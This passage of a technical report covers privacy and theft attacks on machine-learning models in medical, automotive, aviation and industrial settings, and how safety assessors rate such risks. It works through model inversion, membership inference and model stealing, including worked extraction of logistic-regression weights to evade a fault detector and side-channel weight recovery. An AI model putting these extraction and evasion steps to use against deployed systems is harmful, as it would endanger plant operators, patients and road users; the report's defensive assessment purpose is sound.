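The privacy budget ε sets how strict the guarantee is, and δ is a small allowance for failure (zero in the warfarin study). With ε = 1, one patient's data can make a given result at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 5 the factor is 148, and with ε = 20 it is about 485 million, which guarantees almost no privacy.

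The researchers used two methods. One adds noise to the function that the regression minimises, and the other adds noise to a summary of the dataset and trains an ordinary model on the result. They built 100 models with each method at each of five budgets: 0.25, 1, 5, 20 and 100.

To test how the noise would affect patients, the researchers simulated a 90-day clinical trial with patients drawn from the 853. One arm started on the standard fixed dose of 10 mg a day, another on a dose from the ordinary genetic model, and a third on a dose from a private model. They then followed clinical protocols to adjust the doses according to simulated blood tests, and used published risk figures to convert each day's clotting level into a risk of stroke, bleeding and death.

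The table gives the results for private regression.

| Privacy budget ε | Inferring VKORC1 | Patients, compared with the fixed starting dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 1 | Only about 5 points better than guessing at ε = 1 | Higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death |
| 5 | Significantly easier for patients in the training data than for others | Higher risk of all three |
| 20 and 100 | Nearly as easy as with no protection | Lower risk of stroke and death; no significant change in bleeding |

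At privacy budgets of 5 or less, the risk of death or other harm rose to as much as 1.26 times the level with the fixed dose. The other private method leaked more about VKORC1 at every budget, and it also improved outcomes only at budgets of 20 and above. No budget both protected the gene and improved outcomes, probably because the right dose depends on the gene, so noise that hides the gene also removes information needed to set the dose.

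No real patients took part, 2,644 records is a small dataset for differential privacy, and methods have improved since 2014. But the study shows that a privacy defence can injure people, and that a developer can't judge the danger from prediction error alone. A hospital should have chosen the fixed dose over the strictly private models, because the fixed dose was safer and leaks nothing. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest restricting access to the model instead when privacy and usefulness conflict this directly.

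### Faces and hospital records

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) describes how Fredrikson and colleagues extended inversion to small neural networks in 2015 and reconstructed blurry grey faces. The attacker adjusts the pixels until the model identifies the image as the chosen person. Newer attacks search only among the realistic images a separate generator can produce, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Because the generator may have supplied the detail, a sharp picture is weak evidence of an accurate one.

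In a face classifier, each class is one person, so a typical example of the class identifies that person. Inverting the class "worn bearing" would instead give a vibration pattern that many bearings share.

Language models can reproduce actual records. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 hospital records and found that the models regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information. The researchers also reviewed 200 outputs by hand and found 98 more cases of potentially sensitive details, such as diagnoses and family relationships.

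Results are more reassuring for models that process coded health records. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, gave such a model part of a patient's record and had it repeatedly generate the rest. They flagged a patient if more than 30% of the continuations contained a sensitive diagnosis. They flagged nobody when they gave the model only demographic facts, but with the first 50 codes of each record they flagged 202 patients for mental health conditions, 72% of them correctly.

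A correct prediction doesn't prove that the model memorised the patient. Tonekaboni and colleagues treat one prediction of alcohol abuse as suspicious because the record contained little besides a history of falls, but a doctor might have suspected alcohol too.

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by comparing patients in the training data with patients outside it. They gave a model trained on 228,508 patients just enough of each record to identify the patient uniquely. For patients with depression, the best version of the model generated the diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations if they were in the training data and 16.8% if they were not.

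The researchers trained a second model on records that each ended with a random label, A or B. Only memorisation could help a model predict such a label. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.5 for others. A model deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients scored 1.0 on those patients.

This model had only about 50 million parameters, and Li and colleagues found that larger models memorise more. The overfitted model may also be a better guide for an owner who trains a fault classifier on a few hundred failures.

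### Was this record in the training data?

Models are often slightly more confident about records they were trained on than about other records. Membership inference uses this difference to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker uses reference models to estimate how confident the model would be with and without that record in training, then compares those estimates with the model's actual confidence. Learning that a person's record was in the training data can itself reveal sensitive information, for example if everyone in the data had cancer.

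Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured this risk separately for each patient. For each of seven medical datasets they trained 200 models on different random selections of patients. They scored each record as

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence (on a log-odds scale) of models trained on the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those of the other models. If the means are 4 and 2 and both standard deviations are 1, the score is Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92.

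The average score across all patients was close to guessing, but some patients scored almost 1. In a dataset of skin images, about one patient in ten scored 0.95 or more with the largest model, and none did with the smallest. Unusual records were the most exposed. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable records as in the dataset overall. If the same holds in plants, records of rare faults would be the easiest to identify, and an average score from the supplier would hide this.

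### Process data that stays in a model

A plant's measurements can be sensitive even if it has little personal data. CISA uses the term "ephemeral OT data" for readings such as voltage, temperature, pressure and flow, which can give insight into an organisation's activities or a system's behaviour. CISA warns that training a model on these readings may make them accessible through the model or keep them in it statistically for longer. The guidance doesn't estimate how much an attacker could recover.

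The vibration alarm from the poisoning example stores a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2. These describe how the machine normally runs, though they reveal none of the 1,000 original readings, and they remain in the alarm after the owner has deleted those readings. A model that predicts vibration from load and temperature reveals more, because anyone who can query it can learn the normal vibration at any load.

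The evidence for plants is mostly by analogy. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that inversion techniques now extend to time series and medical signals, which resemble sensor data in form.

### Privacy or safety?

One view is that inversion does not belong in a safety assessment. It changes neither the model nor its outputs, so a machine that was safe before the leak is still safe afterwards. Rules on personal data and trade secrets already cover the loss. EASA's decision not to list inversion separately fits this view.

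The opposing view is that attackers use what they learn. CISA points out that centralising operational data lets attackers create "a more targeted engineering impact", and a model that discloses the same data could help them in the same way. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) adds that an attacker may be able to train a substitute model on reconstructed data and then use that model to prepare evasion. The contractor at the generator, for instance, could use the reconstructed data to keep a false vibration signal consistent with the load.

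Mission data could help an attacker too. Membership inference on a military model that recognises objects in aerial photographs might confirm that the model's owner had photographed a particular site. The people there could then move or prepare an ambush.

The second view is more convincing for plants and military systems, but the attacker still needs a way to cause the harm, and someone who can already read the plant's database doesn't need inversion. The leak matters most when the model is accessible in places where its training data isn't, as when a vendor trains on an isolated plant's records and keeps the model on its own servers. In that case, an assessor should list inversion as a possible step towards another attack.

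### Showing less

The simplest defence is to return less information, such as a label instead of a set of probabilities. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* explains that detailed probabilities give an attacker more information to guide the search. But operators use the probabilities too, and without them a 51% fault warning looks the same as a 99% one. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* describes attacks that need only labels, so this defence mainly makes inversion slower.

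Explanations create a similar conflict. CISA recommends them so that operators can check the model's output, but the review of explainable AI cites studies in which attackers inferred more from explanations than from predictions alone. A plant can reasonably show explanations to its operators but omit them from the data it sends to the vendor. Hiding outputs would do little to protect warfarin patients, who have to know their dose.

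### The cost of noise today

Developers now usually apply differential privacy during training. At each step, the program calculates a gradient for each record, shortens any that exceed a set length, averages them and adds random noise before updating the parameters. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies and found that strict privacy budgets often severely reduced accuracy, with uneven effects across patient groups.

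The loss depends heavily on the weights training starts from. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained chest X-ray classifiers on five datasets. The table gives the classifiers' average AUC, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Starting point | No privacy | ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
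| Pretrained on labelled chest X-rays | 87.1 | 82.1 |
| The same, with private pretraining | 84.4 | 77.2 |
| Pretrained on unlabelled natural images | 85.7 | 73.2 |
| Pretrained on labelled natural images | 84.6 | 66.8 |
| No pretraining | 63.9 | 52.1 |

The best result does not protect the patients whose X-rays were used in pretraining. On the smallest dataset, with 12,000 training images, the score of the model pretrained on labelled natural images fell from 88.5 to 59.4. Many plants have far fewer than 12,000 fault records and no suitable pretrained model.

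Differential privacy also protects single records, but a plant usually wants to hide a pattern across many records. Suppose the owner of the vibration alarm limits readings to between 90 and 120. Changing one of the 1,000 readings can then move the mean by at most 0.03, so at ε = 1 the standard method adds noise of about 0.03. The threshold stays near 106 and still reveals how the machine normally runs.

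To hide a production run of 200 readings, the owner would have to treat the whole run as one record. The mean could then move by up to 6, and the noise would typically be about 6 too, as large as the whole margin between the mean and the threshold. With the threshold at 100, the alarm would sound about half the time in normal operation, and with it at 112, the alarm would miss the worn bearing that vibrates at 109.

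## How does model stealing work, and when does a stolen copy endanger the system?

Adding noise to hide training records doesn't prevent someone from stealing the model. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives an extreme example. A training program that ignores its data and sets every parameter to zero is perfectly private, but anyone who can query the model can still work out that its parameters are zero.

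A thief can calculate the parameters from the model's outputs, train a substitute model on those outputs, or copy the stored parameters from a file or device. The first two methods require queries, but copying works even if no outsider has ever queried the model.

### Solving for the parameters

The calculation is easiest for logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no questions such as whether a machine is about to fail. The model multiplies d input values by weights, adds a bias β, and turns the total into a probability p. Rearranged, this gives

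ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + β.

The attacker chooses the inputs and reads p, so each query gives one linear equation. The attacker must find d weights and one bias, so d + 1 queries are enough if the equations are linearly independent.

Suppose a fault model takes two scaled readings, vibration and temperature, and reports a fault when p is above 0.5.

| Vibration | Temperature | p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Result |
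|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0474 | −3 | The bias is −3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1 | The vibration weight is 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1192 | −2 | The temperature weight is 1 |

The model therefore reports a fault when 2 × vibration + temperature exceeds 3. If a worn machine has a vibration of 2 and a temperature of 1, an attacker who controls the vibration sensor now knows that any reading below 1 will hide the fault.

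Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regression models trained on public datasets in this way. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave almost exactly the same probabilities as the originals. At Google's prices at the time, an attack would have cost less than 10 cents.

### Rounded scores and bare labels

If the fault model rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, it would return 0.05, 0.27 and 0.12. The attacker would then calculate weights of 1.95 and 0.95 and a bias of −2.94, which are close enough to plan an attack. In tests on models with several classes, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places had no effect on the stealing attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still worked much better than attacks that used only labels.

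Rounding protects some decision trees better, because their probabilities jump from one branch to the next. To copy a tree, the attacker changes one input at a time and uses the exact probability to recognise each branch. Tramèr and colleagues copied a tree with 26 end points from the online service BigML with 1,150 queries in under 11 minutes. For several other trees, rounding to three or four decimal places made the attack much less successful.

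If a model returns only "fault" or "normal", the attacker has no equations to solve and instead looks for inputs where the answer changes. With the temperature at 0, the example model's answer changes at a vibration of 1.5. With the vibration at 0, it changes at a temperature of 3. These two points determine the line between fault and normal, but not how quickly the probability rises across it. The attacker can find each point to within 0.001 by halving the range from 0 to 4 twelve times, so the attack takes about two dozen queries instead of three.

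In the tests by Tramèr and colleagues, this kind of search took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with exact probabilities. That many queries would still be practical on most online services. The contractor who services the generator's vibration sensor would find the search harder, because he can vary only one reading and each attempt may appear on the operators' screen. He could learn how much vibration triggers a warning under the current load, but not the weights of the other readings.

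### Training a substitute

An attacker can also train a new model on the original's outputs. In one version, the attacker trains a rough copy, finds the inputs on which the copy's predictions are least certain, queries the original on those inputs, and retrains the copy. Tramèr and colleagues needed only 827 label queries on average to copy logistic regression models this way, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 99% of tested inputs.

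Neural networks take more queries to copy. Tramèr and colleagues trained a small network with 2,225 parameters and copied it using the probabilities it returned. With 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 98.17% of test inputs, and with 11,125 queries, on 99.96%. When they used only labels, copying small networks took 108,200 queries on average and produced 99.16% agreement.

### Calculating a neural network's parameters

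Many networks consist of neurons that output their weighted total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network changes linearly until a neuron switches on or off, which causes a kink. Suppose a neuron in a network with one hidden layer has weights 2 and −1, and the output multiplies its result by 3. When the neuron switches on, the gradient of the output changes by (6, −3). An attacker who measures the gradient on both sides of the kink learns that the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The attacker doesn't need their overall size, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged. The attacker must still determine which side of the kink the neuron is active on and, in a deeper network, repeat the process for the next layer.

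In 2020, Carlini and colleagues used this approach to extract a network with 100,000 parameters in about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computation. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Navigating the Deep* that the method failed on deeper networks. Their own version recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of only eight neurons each. They assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, can submit any input and sees the raw numerical outputs, which the network calculates with 64-bit precision.

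Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, copied networks using only the labels they output. The networks had 16 neurons in each of four or six hidden layers and were trained on small pictures of digits or clothing. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. It took about 5.3 billion queries for the four-layer networks and about 106 billion for the six-layer ones, although they all had only around 14,000 parameters. The copies agreed with the originals on at least 98% of random-noise inputs, but this result is less informative about agreement on real pictures.

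Deeper networks remain harder to copy. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), the same researchers showed that some neurons are almost always active, and that finding an input that switches one off becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. They found a way to recover such neurons from later layers instead.

Other work is removing some of the assumptions. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recovered the architecture of every convolutional network (a type widely used for images) they tested, from either raw outputs or labels. But more ambitious targets are still hard to copy. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, a working draft, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) attacked two networks trained on CIFAR10 photographs. They had access to gradients and internal values that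 a real attacker would lack, yet their copies agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time.

For now, someone who wants to steal a large neural network would therefore do better to train a substitute or take the parameters from storage.

### Taking the parameters from a device

The simplest way to steal a model is to copy its file from a backup drive, a service engineer's laptop or the device's memory chip. If the file is not encrypted, the copy is exact, and the attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning to make it.

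An attacker who can't read the memory may still be able to recover the parameters from the hardware's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, which is called a side-channel attack. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes BarraCUDA, a side-channel attack on the NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer for running models inside robots and other devices. The attacker places an electromagnetic probe near the graphics processor, feeds in chosen inputs, and makes about 15 million recordings over 10 days. The attacker must also know the model's architecture.

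To find a weight, the attacker guesses its value, simulates the emissions that this value would cause, and compares them with the recordings. The correct guess should give the best match. The search is manageable because the attacker can test one weight at a time instead of trying every combination. A weight stored in 8 bits has 256 possible values, so 1,000 such weights require 256,000 guesses.

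BarraCUDA recovers weights and biases from convolutional layers, which is less than a complete working model. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports no earlier attack that recovered all layers of a realistic trained model from an edge device (one that runs the model itself instead of relying on a remote server). Side-channel attacks have a longer history against encryption, where the secret is much smaller. The paper compares its models with the AES cipher, for which an attacker has to recover 16 key bytes. Even the small networks that Ito and colleagues attacked have thousands of weights. An error in an early layer can also spoil the recovery of later ones.

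The type of chip also affects how easily a model can be stolen, because a processor that performs many multiplications at once mixes their signals. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) cites an attack on one accelerator that worked only for filters with a single input and output channel. It also cites Maji and colleagues, who recovered networks from several microcontrollers by measuring power. Simple controllers in a plant may therefore be easier targets than a powerful vision computer in a car.

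Most of these attacks need a probe on or very near the chip. *Kraken* (2026) reports detectable emissions at a greater distance from an RTX 4090 graphics card running a language model. The result is a proof of concept for leakage, so an assessor should not yet assume that someone outside a locked cabinet can copy the model inside.

### A unit on the attacker's bench

An air gap keeps outsiders from connecting to a device, but it doesn't protect a device that an attacker physically has. A buyer can order the same controller, take a camera unit from a scrapped car, or recover a crashed drone. An insider can remove a unit from the plant or copy one that comes in for repair. On a bench, the attacker can replace the sensor with a signal generator, submit any input, and repeat a measurement as often as necessary. The owner gets no logs or alarms. An attacker who destroys the unit while opening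 it may be able to buy another.

The table shows how this changes the number of queries an attacker can send, assuming an online service allows 1,000 queries a day and the same model on a bench answers 1,000 a second. The query counts come from Tramèr and colleagues, except in the last row, where they come from Ito and colleagues.

| Target and method | Queries | Online service | On the bench |
|---|---|---|---|
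| Logistic regression, exact probabilities | 41 | Same day | Less than a second |
| Logistic regression, labels only | 2,050 | 3 days | 2 seconds |
| Substitute for a small neural network, labels only | 108,200 | 109 days | Less than 2 minutes |
| Parameters of a network with four hidden layers, labels only | 5.3 billion | 14,500 years | 2 months |

The last row assumes that the device accepts any input and calculates with high precision. Many small devices round their calculations heavily to save power. This may defeat the method, but the attacker could still train a substitute.

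Buying a unit helps an attacker most when every unit contains the same model, as in a mass-produced car. A plant that trains a model on data from its own generator may have the only copy, so buying the same controller would give an attacker the hardware and software but not the model's parameters. The attacker would have to steal the model from the plant or from whoever trained it, and the owner might notice that a unit was missing.

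### What does a copy add to an attack?

EASA warns that an oracle attack can compromise intellectual property, and that what the attacker learns can also help with evasion, poisoning or extraction. Tramèr and colleagues similarly argue that someone who knows a spam, malware or network-intrusion detector can look for inputs that it misses.

Transfer rates give a rough test of this argument as it applies to evasion. Goodfellow and colleagues' altered digits succeeded about twice as often when they were prepared on the target itself instead of another network. The difference was much larger for Xie and colleagues' umbrellas.

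These experiments compare a perfect copy with an unrelated model, and most stolen copies would be somewhere in between. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Papernot and colleagues in which substitutes with only about 80% accuracy produced evasion inputs that transferred "with high probability". They don't give the transfer rate, so it is unclear how much an attacker gains by improving a copy from 80% to 99%.

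A copy also lets the attacker practise in private. An attacker who fears setting off the alarm on a plant's anomaly detector can test attacks on the copy and use only the version that works on the real system. The attacker doesn't always need the parameters for this, and can, for example, test altered road signs on the same model of car as the target.

A stolen copy can also make inversion easier. Tramèr and colleagues studied a face-recognition model trained on 40 people. Reconstructing all 40 faces by querying the original would have taken about 800,000 queries. Copying the model took 41,216 queries, and the attacker could then reconstruct the faces offline. Some models store training examples among their parameters, so stealing the model exposes those examples directly.

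EASA's argument is therefore sound, but a copy is useful only to someone who can also influence the system's sensors or data. The contractor at the generator can already do that and may not need a copy.

### Should a safety case depend on secrecy?

Cryptographers design ciphers assuming that the attacker knows everything except the key. By the same reasoning, a safety case (the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe) should hold even if the attacker knows the model. Owners may never find out that someone has copied their model. They also can't replace its parameters as easily as a password, because a new model needs training and testing, and in aviation perhaps a new approval.

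EASA partly supports this view. In its concept paper, it acknowledges that no commonly recognised protection for machine learning has proved effective in all cases, and that protection may degrade faster than for standard aviation technology. EASA therefore recommends designing systems to fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks.

Few models are likely to pass on their own, since even the most robust ones in Bunzel's comparison made many mistakes under attack. But the safety case covers the whole system, which can include protection outside the model. For example, the generator could shut down at a fixed vibration limit, whatever the model predicts. This limit would need its own sensor, since otherwise the contractor's washer would defeat both the model and the limit.

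Safety cases should assume that the attacker knows the model. Secrecy is still worth having because it delays an attack, but the delay does not make the system safe.

### Which protections survive capture?

Most protections against theft work in only some of these situations.

| Measure | Attacker who can only send queries | Attacker who has copied the model file | Attacker who has the device |
|---|---|---|---|
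| Query limit | Helps for large models | No effect | Weak if the attacker can reset or bypass it |
| Labels instead of probabilities | Raises the number of queries | No effect | Helps if the probabilities never leave the chip |
| Watermark | May prove theft later | May prove theft later | May prove theft later |
| Encrypted parameters | No effect | Strong if the key is elsewhere | Weak if the attacker can extract the key |
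| Tamper-resistant hardware | No effect | Helps by protecting the key | Makes copying harder, but queries still work |

A query limit that stops someone from copying a large network will probably not protect a logistic regression model, because copying one can take only 41 queries, which look like ordinary use. Limits can also interfere with the safety function. A fault detector has to evaluate every new reading, so its owner can restrict who submits inputs but can't cap the number of readings it evaluates.

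Watermarking identifies a stolen model after the theft. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs and later checks whether a suspect model gives the same answers. This may help the owner sue a competitor, but it does not stop a saboteur who keeps the copy private. A watermark closely resembles a backdoor, so the supplier should tell the assessor about it and test that the secret inputs can't cause a dangerous output.

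Encryption is most useful while a model is in storage or on its way to a plant. If an air-gapped plant receives new versions on a USB drive, someone who finds the drive can't read an encrypted model without the key. The device that runs the model usually has to decrypt the parameters before it can use them, so someone who opens the device may be able to get the key or the decrypted values.

Tamper-resistant hardware keeps the key and the decrypted parameters inside a protected chip, and some designs erase the key when they detect an intrusion. The chip may still leak information through its emissions, so it needs separate protection against that. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes adding such protection to Edge TPUs, Google's small chips for running models on devices. Neither measure prevents an attacker from feeding inputs to a working unit and training a substitute on its outputs.

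An owner who expects to lose units, such as an operator of military drones, could make each captured unit less useful to an attacker by training different models for different batches. A model copied from one drone would then be only a substitute for the models in other batches. This helps less if attacks transfer well between the models, and the owner has to test every version separately.

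## How is each attack rated for safety and operational impact?

A rating combines the feasibility of an attack with its severity, or how bad the consequences would be if it succeeded. The assessor starts from what the model does in the machine rather than from a list of attacks, because poisoning, evasion and a stolen copy of the model can all lead to the same failure, such as a missed stop sign.

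For example, a car might use a camera model to read stop signs and speed limits, then brake or accelerate without the driver's approval. The model can go wrong in five ways.

| Output | What the car does | Worst plausible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed sign | Drives into the junction | Side collision at speed |
| False sign | Brakes hard on an open road | The car behind hits it |
| Late reading | Brakes after the line | Stops in the path of crossing traffic |
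| No reading at all | Hands over to the driver, or carries on | Anything from nothing to a collision |
| Misleading but plausible: 30 read as 80 | Speeds up in a town | Hits a pedestrian at high speed |

Misleading but plausible outputs are the hardest to catch. A simple range check would reject a limit of 800, but it would accept an incorrect limit of 80 because 80 is a normal value. Misleading outputs also affect operations. For example, owners will probably switch the function off after a few false stops.

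Safety engineers have often rated these consequences already, since an ordinary model error has the same effects. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017) describes SAHARA, a method that builds on their work. The engineers first classify hazards under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. They then score each security threat for resources, know-how and criticality, and pass it to the safety analysis only if its criticality is above 2. This saves effort, but it could exclude an attack that is harmless alone but dangerous in combination with others, such as one that silences a monitor.

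### Road vehicles: ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434 is the main cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes the standard's procedure. The assessor identifies assets and threats, rates the impact, traces the attack paths, rates their feasibility, determines a risk value and decides how to treat the risk.

The impact rating covers harm to road users in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), each rated negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety category follows ISO 26262, according to *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022), so "severe" means life-threatening or fatal injuries. A manufacturer's own losses, such as the cost of a recall, count only if the manufacturer adds categories for them.

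The missed stop sign might rate severe for safety, major for financial loss, moderate for operation and negligible for privacy. Averaging these ratings would be a mistake, because on a scale from 0 (negligible) to 3 (severe), an attack that can kill someone would score 1.5, halfway between moderate and major.

For feasibility, the standard offers three example methods. The most detailed one adds up points for what the attacker needs:

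| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

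A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Suppose an expert who owns the same model of car as the target needs a month to design a sticker that keeps the car from detecting a stop sign. The attacker uses public information and an office printer, and can put up the sticker on any quiet night. The attack scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise, 0 for knowledge, 1 for opportunity and 0 for equipment. The total is 11, so feasibility is high.

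The assessor then looks up the risk value, from 1 to 5, in a matrix. Manufacturers may design their own. The standard's example, parts of which *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) and *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) reproduce, gives these values:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
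|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The sticker gets a 5. If several attack paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests using the most feasible one. Unscrewing the sign takes only a spanner and scores 1 point in total, so the missed stop sign would get a 5 even if the sticker were much harder to design. Breier and Hou use such comparisons to decide when a simple path makes specialist tests of a sophisticated one irrelevant. This applies only if both paths do the same damage.

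Such overlaps are hard to see in long tables. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) adds countermeasures and consequences to attack graphs, so that an assessor who changes one part of the system can see which risks change. The paper applies the method to ISO/SAE 21434 and to a railway specification, CLC/TS 50701.

The manufacturer can avoid the risk by removing the automatic response, reduce it by checking signs against a map, share it with a supplier or insurer, or retain it. If the manufacturer shares the risk, or retains it based on an assumption, it has to record the reasons. After any reduction, the assessor rates the attack again to get the residual risk.

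### Aircraft: AMC 20-42

For aircraft, EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) describes an acceptable way to show that a product is secure enough to certify. Applicants may use another method if EASA agrees. The assessor describes the security environment, assets and attack paths, works out the safety consequences, and estimates the threat that remains with existing protection. If the combination of severity and difficulty of attack is unacceptable, the applicant adds protection, tests it and repeats the assessment until every remaining risk is acceptable.

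Each attack's severity is rated on the scale of failure conditions that aircraft designers already use. A major condition significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload. A hazardous one may seriously injure or kill a few people, and a catastrophic one usually destroys the aircraft. The scale doesn't cover financial losses or privacy, so an airline has to assess the cost of cancelled flights separately.

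Much of this practice is based on ED-203A, an industry document. According to Pen Test Partners' *Aviation Cyber Security*, ED-203A's threat scores depend on how the attacker prepares, when the attack is possible and what the attack requires. The assessor rates protection from 0 to 30 and must cover every system whose failure could be major or worse. For small aeroplanes, the *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* requires treatment only of threats that can cause hazardous or catastrophic conditions.

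The same severity can also lead to different decisions. EASA notes that a threat with a major effect may be unacceptable for a large aeroplane but acceptable for a large helicopter.

One of EASA's examples is a model that finds the runway in a camera image and displays landing guidance to the pilot of a small aircraft in daylight. The system can contribute to failures rated as severe as "hazardous". If it were connected to the autopilot, the applicant would have to consider more severe failures, even with the same model and the same attack.

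AMC 20-42 covers "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", which fits a hacked data link better than false markings painted on a runway. An assessor should still include such markings, because EASA tells machine-learning applicants to consider evasion. The applicant should agree early on which editions of the standards apply, because AMC 20-42 refers to ED-202A and its US equivalent, DO-326A, while the software-tool company LDRA already describes a DO-326B.

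### Industrial plants: IEC 62443

Industrial plant owners often use IEC 62443-3-2, published in 2020. Under this standard, the owner divides the plant into zones of equipment and the conduits that connect them, assesses the risk to each, and sets a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 protects against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

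The result therefore applies to a zone rather than to an attack. A fault model and the controller beside it may get the same target, even though only the model is vulnerable to a slightly altered vibration signal. An assessor using this scheme needs a separate list of the model's wrong outputs.

An earlier draft of the standard also tried to calculate how much protection a zone needs. It divided the actual risk by a tolerable risk of 4, so a risk of 16 required a fourfold reduction. Nobody can measure whether a firewall makes attacks four times rarer, and *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) argues that it seems a fallacy to quantify risk reduction in security as engineers do in safety. The paper also objects that the draft gave no justification for the 4.

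### Why a failure rate does not describe an attacker

Safety engineers can count how often random failures occur. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) includes two schemes that rank hazards by likelihood. The top likelihood level in the US military standard MIL-STD-882E is "likely to occur often in the life of an item", and NASA's is a probability above 80%. An attack has no stable frequency, because it can go from unheard of to common when someone publishes instructions.

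The model's own error rate doesn't help either. Let W be the set of inputs on which the model is wrong. A test on ordinary inputs estimates

P(X ∈ W), where X is a random input from normal operation.

An attacker instead chooses an input x from the set R of inputs they can produce, and needs only one x that is in both R and W. Even if W is so small that ordinary inputs almost never fall into it, the attacker may still find such an x by following the gradient.

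Suppose a pedestrian detector makes no errors on 30,000 random test images. The developer can be 95% confident that its error rate on images like these is below about 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If someone then finds a printed pattern that hides a pedestrian every time, the error rate for people carrying it is 100%. The 1 in 10,000 bound is still correct for images like those in the test, but it doesn't apply to images of people carrying the pattern.

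Redundancy calculations fail in the same way. If two detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. But if a pattern designed to defeat one also defeats the other 40% of the time, roughly the transfer rate Goodfellow and colleagues found for altered digits, the chance of a double miss is 0.4, which is 400,000 times higher.

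An attacker can also choose when to cause a failure. If random failures are equally likely at any time in a two-hour flight and landing takes 5 minutes, about 4% of them will happen during landing, whereas an attacker can aim for landing every time.

EASA wants conservative estimates of how often a model fails, but cautions that they rest on average errors and acknowledges that it is difficult to relate probability in machine learning to safety analysis. For deliberate attacks, assessors rate how feasible an attack is instead of how often it occurs. They can also assume that the attacker completely controls the model's output and check whether the rest of the system prevents harm. Where necessary, EASA adds security testing from a potential adversary's perspective. Such a test can prove that an attack works, but a failed attempt shows only that the testers did not succeed with the time and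 methods they had.

### How far to trust a feasibility score

The sticker's score depends heavily on who is attacking. If the first person to design it needs five months instead of one, the time score rises from 4 to 17 and the total from 11 to 24, so feasibility drops to low and the risk falls from 5 to 3. If that person publishes the design, anyone can print it within a day, and the risk returns to 5 even though the car hasn't changed.

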